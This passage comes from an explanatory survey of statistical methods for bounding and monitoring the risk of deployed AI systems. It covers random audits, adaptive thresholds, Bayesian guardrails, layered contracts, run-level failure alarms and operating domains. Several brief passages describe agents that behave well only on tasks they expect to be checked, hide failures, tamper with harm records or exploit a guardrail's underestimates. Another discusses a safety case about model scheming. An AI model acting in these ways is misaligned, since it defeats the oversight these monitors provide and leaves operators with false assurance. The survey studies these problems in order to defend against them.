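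Let ℓᵢ be 1 if interaction i was a failure and 0 otherwise. Let πᵢ be the probability of grading it, and let Aᵢ be 1 if someone does grade it and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

(1/t) · Σ Aᵢℓᵢ / πᵢ.

Each graded failure counts 1/πᵢ times, to account for the failures that nobody graded. Aᵢ/πᵢ has an average of 1 whatever happened before it, so the accumulated error is a martingale, which is what a confidence sequence needs. This is true for any pattern of traffic, even if users react to earlier answers, the company changes the model halfway through, or an attacker writes every prompt, because the probability comes from the operator's random choices of which answers to grade.

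Suppose a service has a million conversations in a month, and graders find 150 failures in a random sample of 10,000. The estimated failure rate is 1.5%, or 15,000 failures, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 1.3% to 1.7%. A confidence sequence would be somewhat wider but would let the operator check the estimate throughout the month. Both intervals describe the failures that occurred, but establishing a very low failure rate still takes many labels.

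*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) uses the same reasoning for experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of a product. An earlier method modelled software errors as a Poisson process, a standard model of events that occur at random times. The paper derives its martingale from the random assignment, so it needs no model of when errors occur. It assumes that one user's version does not affect another user's outcome. An audit avoids that assumption if the operator waits until each interaction has finished before randomly choosing whether to grade it, because grading can then affect only later interactions.

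The choice of which tasks to check must also be unpredictable to the agent, which may otherwise behave well only on those tasks. Every interaction must have some chance of being selected, so a service that deletes certain conversations before sampling cannot include them in its claim. Graders must be able to recognise failures.

Interactions need not all have the same chance of selection. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study companies that use a language model to score customer-service records and pay people to check some of the scores. They prove that checking only the records that look uncertain can give a biased result, even with unlimited human labels. To correct this, they weight each checked record by one over its probability of selection and keep some routine checking of all records.

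For example, suppose an automatic grader flags 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 10% of the flagged ones and 0.5% of the rest are failures. People grade 20% of the flagged conversations and 1% of the others. They should find about 100 failures in the first group, which count five times each, and about 4.75 in the second, which count 100 times each. The weighted total is 975, the true number of failures. Using the failure rate among flagged conversations as the overall rate would give 10% instead of just under 1%. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies confidence sequences to a similar problem in accounting, where auditors are also more likely to draw some items than others.

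### From past traffic to future traffic

However good the audit is, a claim about next month needs a further assumption. Two services could have identical records up to June 30. In July, one performs as before, but a newly published jailbreak makes the other fail constantly. Any method that uses only the records gives both services the same figure for July, so it cannot be right about both.

A monitor can reverse its bets to collect evidence that a threshold is safe. Timans and colleagues state that this conclusion holds indefinitely if the distribution never changes, but not if it shifts.

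*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a guarantee about future cases under the stronger assumption that they are independent draws from the calibration distribution, or from another distribution whose density ratio to it is known exactly. In standard conformal prediction with 500 calibration cases and a target of 10%, there is a 48% chance of drawing a calibration sample whose threshold leads to more than 10% errors. The paper's method adds a larger safety margin so that, with high probability, the risk on a new case stays within the target at every stage as the calibration sample grows.

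A developer could make a weaker assumption, for instance that the failure rate will rise by at most half a percentage point in the next month. If an audit set an upper limit of 1.7%, the developer could then claim that the rate will stay at or below 2.2% for that month. Years of audits might make the assumption plausible, but they cannot rule out a larger rise.

### Correcting the threshold after each error

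A system can adjust its threshold continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) guarantees that the share of errors approaches a chosen rate α over a long run, on any sequence of data. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), this guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the sequence.

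At step t, the system builds its answer set as if the tolerated error rate were α_t. It then learns the right answer and sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. An error makes the next set larger, and a success makes it slightly smaller.

The proof is short. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so no error can occur and α_t rises. If α_t goes above 1, the set is empty, so an error is certain and α_t falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

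average error rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (Tγ).

The numerator stays bounded as T grows, so the difference shrinks to zero. The argument does not rely on a probability distribution, so it would hold even if an opponent chose every question after studying the system.

With a 1% target, a starting level of 1% and a step size of 0.005, the formula guarantees that the number of errors exceeds 1% of the steps by at most three, however long the run. Each error lowers the level by 0.00495, so three in quick succession push it below zero. The system then returns every possible answer for nearly 100 steps before it can leave any out again.

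Gibbs and Candès used the adaptive method to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage. Its coverage over two-year windows stayed within the variation expected from chance. A fixed error level failed badly for some of the stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

For a chatbot's output filter, blocking every answer is equivalent to using the set that contains every possible answer. The operator must promptly learn whether each answer that got through was unsafe. If this feedback arrives 1,000 answers late, any number of those 1,000 could be errors.

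### A good average can hide a bad week

A procedure can meet a long-run error rate while giving useless answers. If it returned the set of all possible answers for 99 of every 100 questions and an empty set for the other one, its error rate would be exactly 1%, regardless of what the questions were.

Opoku and Banahene (2026) provide more realistic evidence in *PromptShift-CRC*. Their method for language models gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, relies on recent prompts when the current one looks unfamiliar, and updates the error level as above. They prove that the long-run bound is the same for any choice of weights, so even absurd weights would pass a test of long-run coverage because the update compensates for them.

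The experiments therefore measured errors just after a change in the data, with a target rate of 10%. On simulated streams, PromptShift-CRC had an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 21.4% when its update was switched off. A simple method with the same update and a short window of recent cases did slightly better, at 8.8%. When GPT-2 continued prompts of varying toxicity, the error rate was 9.5% for PromptShift-CRC and 10.0% for the simple method. Tests planned in advance to favour the weights found no consistent advantage. The update accounted for most of the reduction in errors, and the main benefit of the weights was that they removed the need to choose a window length.

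On a benchmark of exam questions, every online method met its error target. But the thresholds were so high that a system that sought help whenever the threshold passed a preset level would have done so on at least 99.9% of questions, even though the underlying model answered about 60% of them correctly.

Opoku and Banahene also derive the error rate for any period of K steps. It is α plus a second term, which is the fall in the level over the period divided by Kγ. A long stretch without errors can raise the level, which allows more errors later. In the example with a 1% target, 9,800 steps without an error would raise the level from 1% to 50%. The system could then make about 100 errors in a row before it returned every possible answer, and its overall error rate would be only slightly above 1%.

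An operator can prevent this by capping the level at its starting value. The proof of the upper bound still holds and now applies to every period, so the number of errors in any K consecutive steps is at most three more than 1% of K. An output filter needs such a cap anyway, because letting every answer through may not cause an error that would bring the level back down. The cap leads to more blocking, since a run without errors can no longer raise the level above its starting value.

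Like a marginal guarantee, the cap does not protect particular groups. Setting a separate level for each named group would fix this, but each group's labels would then have to be complete and arrive promptly. A rude reply and instructions for a weapon also count the same.

### Bounds from the most cautious plausible theory

Any bound on the risk of the next action requires a model of what that action will do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its approach with a committee whose members have different theories about the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If even the most pessimistic member thinks an action has at most a 1% chance of causing harm, the true chance is at most 1%.

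In the mathematical version, each theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations. It can therefore describe drifting data, users who learn from earlier answers, or an agent that changes its surroundings. The guardrail works as follows:

1. Give each theory a prior weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.
2. Rank the theories from most to least likely. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
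3. Before each action, ask every remaining theory for the probability of harm, and take the highest answer.
4. Block the action if that probability exceeds the tolerated level.

If c is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest answer is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for every action at every step. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its weight cannot grow on average so, by Ville's inequality again, the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, the true theory remains on the list.

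The observations need not be independent or come from a stable distribution. Bengio and colleagues also prove that with independent data, the true theory eventually gets nearly all the weight, but this result does not establish how many observations that takes.

Everything rests on the prior weight of the true theory. If it is zero, the guarantee disappears, and if it is small, the guardrail becomes very cautious. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 5%, so c must be below 0.0005. After some observations, three theories remain:

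| Theory | Current weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 30% |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.05%, but Theory C still has twice the weight it needs to stay on the list, so the guardrail has to use a 30% chance of harm and will probably block the action. For a chatbot with millions of users, probably no one could list theories that include the exact truth, let alone know the true theory's prior weight.

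Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game where the list of theories always included the true one. An agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With c close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With c close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

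A loose limit on risk is unsafe even when the risk is known exactly. A guardrail that used the true theory and allowed up to a 10% chance of harm per action still permitted many explosions, since 25 actions at that level have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

The guardrail also needs a reliable definition of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If an agent hides a failure, the false record counts as evidence for the wrong theory. Both theories should still be on the list when an agent first attempts tampering, so the guardrail could block that attempt if the true theory treats tampering as harm.

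Nobody has yet built such a guardrail for a general-purpose model. Computing the weights exactly is infeasible for rich theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate them. Those networks would make errors, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

### Three promises compared

These differences matter most when a failure is irreversible. A risk monitor can count the failure, and an adaptive threshold can adjust to it, only after it has happened. A bound computed from a list of theories can be used to block the action beforehand, but only if a theory on the list predicts the harm.

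| Method | Promise | Main assumptions | Labels needed | Protection against a first severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running-risk monitoring with random audits | A bound on the average risk or failure rate so far | Random selection of cases and correct grading; some tests also need independent cases | A random sample, which can arrive late | None |
| Online threshold adjustment | An error rate that approaches the target over a long run | A setting that prevents every error, such as blocking all answers | The outcome of every answer that gets through, promptly | None, unless the system happens to be blocking everything |
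| Bounds from a set of theories | An upper limit on the chance of harm from the next action | Enough prior weight on the true theory, correct calculation of the weights and a sound definition of harm | No grade for every action, but observations that help to tell the theories apart | Can block the action, but still allows any risk below the chosen limit |

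## Limiting the claim to a task or operating domain

Many of the difficulties so far come from using one figure to cover whatever people might do with a general-purpose model. A developer can instead limit the claim to one bounded use and restrict what the system can do. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a hospital's assistant answers nurses' questions about drug doses, and that it can read patients' records but do nothing else. The safety claim would cover this assistant, and the same model in a public chatbot would need its own claim. The population problem would remain, but only for the questions that nurses ask on certain wards. Makers of self-driving vehicles already limit their claims in this way.

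### From roads to permissions

An operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers designed a system for and that its safety claim covers. For a self-driving shuttle, these might be the mapped streets of one district, speeds up to 40 km/h, daylight and no snow. If it starts to snow, the shuttle has left its domain, even if it is still driving well. It should then follow a planned fallback, such as pulling over and stopping.

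*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that run on language models. Its domain has five dimensions. Three come from operating domains for vehicles: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and circumstances such as the time of day. The paper adds two for agents: the rules about who may authorise what, and social norms such as privacy. Within the domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint.

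For the hospital's assistant, a full statement would also name the users, the type of task and the model version. It might read: "Version 3, used by registered nurses on two wards, for questions about adult doses, with read-only access to records and at most ten steps before a nurse confirms." The version matters because a new model can fail at a different rate. After an update, Bensalem and colleagues would keep the structure of the checks but re-estimate every probability from new runs.

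A domain is a set of conditions, and a calibrated risk is an average over a distribution on that set. If the distribution changes, the average can rise while the system stays inside its domain, as it can when the mix of tasks changes. For example, if the shuttle's domain includes wet roads, a rainy month can make brake errors more common, but a monitor that checks only for departures from the domain won't detect the change.

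### Three checks on a care robot

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate their design with a robot in an elderly-care facility. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and not disturb anyone who is resting. A language model turns this into a plan, and three layers check the plan as the relevant information becomes available:

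1. The user layer works before the robot has observed anything. It compares the plan with the request, the facility's rules and ethical constraints. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours or goes through a bathroom with the cameras on.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the current situation lies inside the domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows the dim corridor to Room 12 at limited speed.
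3. The functional layer controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of the arm as it hands over the water. When furniture blocks the way in Room 18, it passes an updated map back up so that the robot can replan.

Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, under which a stated property holds with a certain probability if a stated assumption holds. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. For example, the functional layer guarantees collision avoidance only if the robot is inside its operating domain and below the speed limit, and the operational layer guarantees both conditions.

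The paper argues that an adequate design needs at least three layers, because nobody can check a corridor before seeing it or a movement before it begins. This is a good argument for the order of the checks but a weaker one for their number, because the proof counts a single program that makes all three checks in sequence as a hidden three-layer design. The claim is therefore partly a matter of definition. The functional layer also fits robots better than software. An agent that only edits files or issues refunds has no physical movement to restrain, so the nearest equivalent would be a limit on each file operation or payment.

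### Combining the layers' probabilities

Suppose each of the three layers keeps its promise 99% of the time. If these are conditional probabilities, the operational layer succeeds in 99% of the cases where the user layer did, and the functional layer succeeds in 99% of the cases where both others did. The chain rule of probability then gives the exact chance that all three succeed:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 97.0%.

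If the developer knows only each layer's overall success rate, the worst case is that no two layers fail on the same task. Failures then affect 1% + 1% + 1% = 3% of tasks, so all three layers succeed on at least 97%. Neither calculation assumes that the layers fail independently.

The two results differ more when the layers are less reliable. For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues assume overall success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers, which guarantee only a 77% success rate for the whole system. They also assume that the user layer filters out plans that would cause trouble later, which raises the other two layers' conditional success rates to 94% and 96%. The chain rule then gives 85.7%. The assumed rates are illustrative rather than measured.

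They are also inconsistent. Another exact formula in the paper, which uses assumed rates of joint failure, gives a different answer for the same robot, 82.6%. A third formula, which the paper presents as a lower bound, gives 83.0%, slightly above the exact value. It is actually an upper bound, because it adds back the cases in which two layers fail together without correcting for those in which all three fail. The two calculations with 99% do not use this formula and remain correct.

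Each layer checks something different and all three must succeed, so one layer cannot make up for another's failure. If the operational layer's success rate falls to 75%, the overall guarantee falls from 77% to 62%. Raising the other two layers' success rates to 99% brings it back up only to 73%.

Estimating the probabilities is much harder than combining them. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so formulas for independent samples do not apply. If several layers rely on the same language model, one misleading prompt could make them all fail. Bensalem and colleagues know of no method that handles these problems together, and they present their bounds as a target because nobody can yet use them to certify a deployed agent.

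The paper describes two more open problems. A contract should weaken gradually when its assumption is slightly wrong, but this requires a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning, and no suitable measure exists. The design also covers only one agent. When agents send each other instructions, another layer would have to trace each instruction back to a verified person.

### Why reliable steps do not guarantee a reliable run

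A software agent may take dozens of steps, and small failure rates accumulate. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, the whole run succeeds about 60.5% of the time. If 99% is only each step's overall success rate, the run's success rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 99%, if the steps all fail in the same runs.

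*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps depend on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated for each, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. Data on each step separately look the same in both cases, no matter how much a developer collects.

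A developer could try to remove the problem by counting a step as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards. A step that achieves its own goal but makes a later failure inevitable would then count as a failure. But nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, because it depends on what the rest of the run could still achieve. Real agents also recover from some mistakes, for example by repeating a failed search, so a bad step need not ruin the run, and this complicates the calculation further.

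Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' own confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all points in the runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. A guarantee for whole runs therefore needs calibration data from whole runs.

### Predicting failure during a run

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, calibrate on complete trajectories. They start with a verifier, a model that scores an agent's progress after each step, and turn its scores into an alarm:

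1. Collect complete runs with the verifier's scores and a label for whether the final output was correct. Split them into two parts.
2. On one part, train a simple classifier for each step number. From the scores so far, it estimates how much more likely those scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. This ratio is the evidence of failure.
3. In the other part, find the highest ratio that each successful run ever reached. Set the alarm level near the top of these values, with a margin for sampling error.
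4. During a new run, raise an alarm as soon as the ratio exceeds that level.

E-valuator only estimates the ratio, so it sets the alarm level from calibration data. If the ratio were known exactly, it would be a test martingale, and Ville's inequality would give the level. The user chooses α and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, at most a fraction α of successful runs ever trigger the alarm, however many steps they take.

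Each run counts as one data point, so its steps can depend on one another in any way. This solves part of the problem that Xie described, in which each prompt and response depends on what came before. But the runs must be independent draws from the population that the agent will face in use. This assumption could fail if the agent carries memories from one task to the next or if the tasks that users bring change.

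A well-calibrated verifier does not give the same protection. In Sadhuka and colleagues' example, 99% of runs score 0.005 and the rest score 0.5, and each score equals the true chance of success. Rejecting every run that scores below 0.01 loses about half of the successful runs, rather than the 1% or so an operator might expect, because the low-scoring group is large enough to contain about half of all successes.

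In tests with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions, E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit on every set. On one set, with a limit of 40%, it flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but also flagged 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs early saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. This is useful for saving computation, but a 40% limit is very loose, and the tests measured wrong answers rather than unsafe actions.

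The guarantee also limits how often successful runs are interrupted, but not how often failures are missed. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that users can swap the two hypotheses to control missed failures instead. The operator would then treat every run as unsafe until the evidence of safety reached a level calibrated on unsafe runs. With a 5% limit, split between α and δ as in the experiments, setting that level requires at least 116 unsafe runs. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, the developer would have to label about 116,000 runs to find that many. Provoking failures deliberately would be faster, but those failures might not resemble the ones that occur in use.

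### When a claim expires

A bounded claim should specify when it stops applying. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification procedure that does this. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs. The developer then tests random variations of sample inputs to show that the system's failure probability is acceptable. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the domain, so the system needs a separate monitor to recognise them. The developer must test again after any material update or change of domain.

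Their example is an automatic emergency brake that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. The operating domain includes glare, scratches on the lens and ordinary sensor noise. If the car encounters extreme weather that the tests did not cover, the monitor triggers a fallback manoeuvre. The total risk is the sum of the risks under these conditions, each weighted by how often the car encounters that condition, so it too depends on the mix of conditions.

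These expiry rules are clearer than the evidence for the certificate. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours and propose calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. By that formula, estimating a probability to within one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. The braking example contains no test results. The method also assumes that certain model scores follow a normal distribution when the input varies at random. For language models with typing errors in their prompts, the scores often fail a check for normality. The estimates came within 0.2 percentage points of the truth in one comparison, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee does not apply there.

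Safety cases for advanced models have tended to be vaguer about when they expire. In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

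In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report on a review that took about four person-months. They recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why, and that the case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Their main reason is that developers are actively trying to improve situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth, because these make a product more useful. A monitor of users' prompts would not detect such improvements, but new capability tests might.

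The reviewers also could not tell what system the safety case covered. "The model" might or might not have included tools, long-term memory and the surrounding software. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Until a developer defines such terms, nobody can tell whether a deployment has moved outside what the claim covers.

The hospital could set an expiry date for the claim about the dose assistant and list events that would end it early, such as a new model version, a new tool, use in a third ward, or a random audit whose upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors exceeds 2%. The hospital causes most of these events and can record them as they happen, so only the audit requires statistics.

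### Monitoring practice today

Few organisations have an established method for monitoring AI systems after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Practitioners said they lacked trusted standards and were often unsure what to measure. They had trouble choosing baselines and alarm thresholds, detecting drift and getting correct labels. The report collects opinions and published examples, so it cannot show how often monitoring fails in practice.

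It also lists monitoring's heavy dependence on the use case as a barrier, since this makes general tools hard to build. This supports limiting safety claims to a task or operating domain. Pharmacists can define and recognise a dangerous dose error, but no comparable definition of a dangerous error covers everything people ask a public chatbot.

Monitoring is not easy even when a model has a narrow use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. The paper limits its proposal to models that make predictions, such as diagnoses, and excludes language models because monitoring is still unsolved even for the simpler systems.

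Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for a change in the data and a decline in performance. The null hypothesis for performance is

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after deployment, and τ is the largest drop that doctors consider acceptable. With this separation, a hospital need not treat a harmless change in its patients as a failure of the model. However, the performance test runs only after the data test has found a change, so a decline that the data test misses would go unexamined. The tests also assume independent cases and compare samples from two points in time. A hospital that repeated them every month would need to correct for the growing chance of a false alarm.

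### Limits that software can and cannot enforce

Limiting the claim seems to bring back the problem it was meant to solve, because detecting that a system has left its domain is a form of shift detection. Bensalem and colleagues accept that safe operation requires this detection. They cite a test in which leading language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their domain, and 71% when the requests were disguised. The impossibility results for recognising unfamiliar inputs also apply to any boundary that a detector has to learn from examples.

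How serious this objection is depends on the kind of limit:

| Limit | How the system can check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Software refuses any call that is not on the list | A permitted tool can do more than the developer realised |
| Steps, time or spending | Software counts and stops the agent | Harm can occur within the limit |
| Model version | Software compares an identifier | A provider may change the model without changing its name |
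| Users | Software requires a login | People share accounts |
| Type of task | A classifier or a person judges the request | Disguised or ambiguous requests get through |
| User's intent | Someone infers it from the conversation | The same words can serve different purposes |

For the first four limits, the system does not need to learn what normal traffic looks like. If the assistant has no tool for ordering drugs, it cannot order any, however much the nurses' questions change. The software can also block a forbidden action on the agent's first attempt, whereas a shift alarm needs evidence from many cases.

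These limits restrict what the agent does but do not ensure that its answers are correct. An assistant with read-only access can still recommend ten times the right dose. The limits also cover only the official system. Participants at the NIST workshops worried that employees use AI services through personal accounts, where their employer's rules have no effect.

A limit on task type is harder to enforce because the system must judge each request. Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 requests, of which 2% are outside the domain. A filter accepts every legitimate request but misses 12% of the others, so about 24 get through. If the assistant fails on 1% of legitimate requests and, in the worst case, on all 24 of the others, it fails on about 1.2% of the requests it accepts. If people disguise their requests and the filter misses 71%, the rate rises to 2.4%. If nobody disguises their requests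 but 20% are outside the domain, it reaches 3.9%. The claim about legitimate requests stays true in all three cases, but the risk of the whole service again depends on how many requests are outside the domain and whether people disguise them.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend trusting the AI itself as little as possible. They would surround it with simpler guards that engineers can analyse and test by conventional methods, so that the system's safety depends mainly on the guards. This works best when a guard can check a plain fact, such as the size of a payment. A guard that has to recognise other vehicles usually needs its own AI, which engineers must then guard or test as well.

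Developers can sometimes redesign a product so that software checks a limit directly instead of inferring it. For example, if the dose assistant requires the nurse to select a patient's record, ordinary software can check from the date of birth that the patient is an adult, and the assistant doesn't have to infer this from the question. A fixed menu of tasks would leave even less to infer, but would remove some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive.

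A user's menu choices cannot establish their intent. Rao and colleagues report that even developers of tools for analysing conversations acknowledge that they cannot be certain why a user made a request. For example, a nurse who wants to avoid a fatal dose and one who wants to give it could log in with the same permissions, select the same patient and type the same question.
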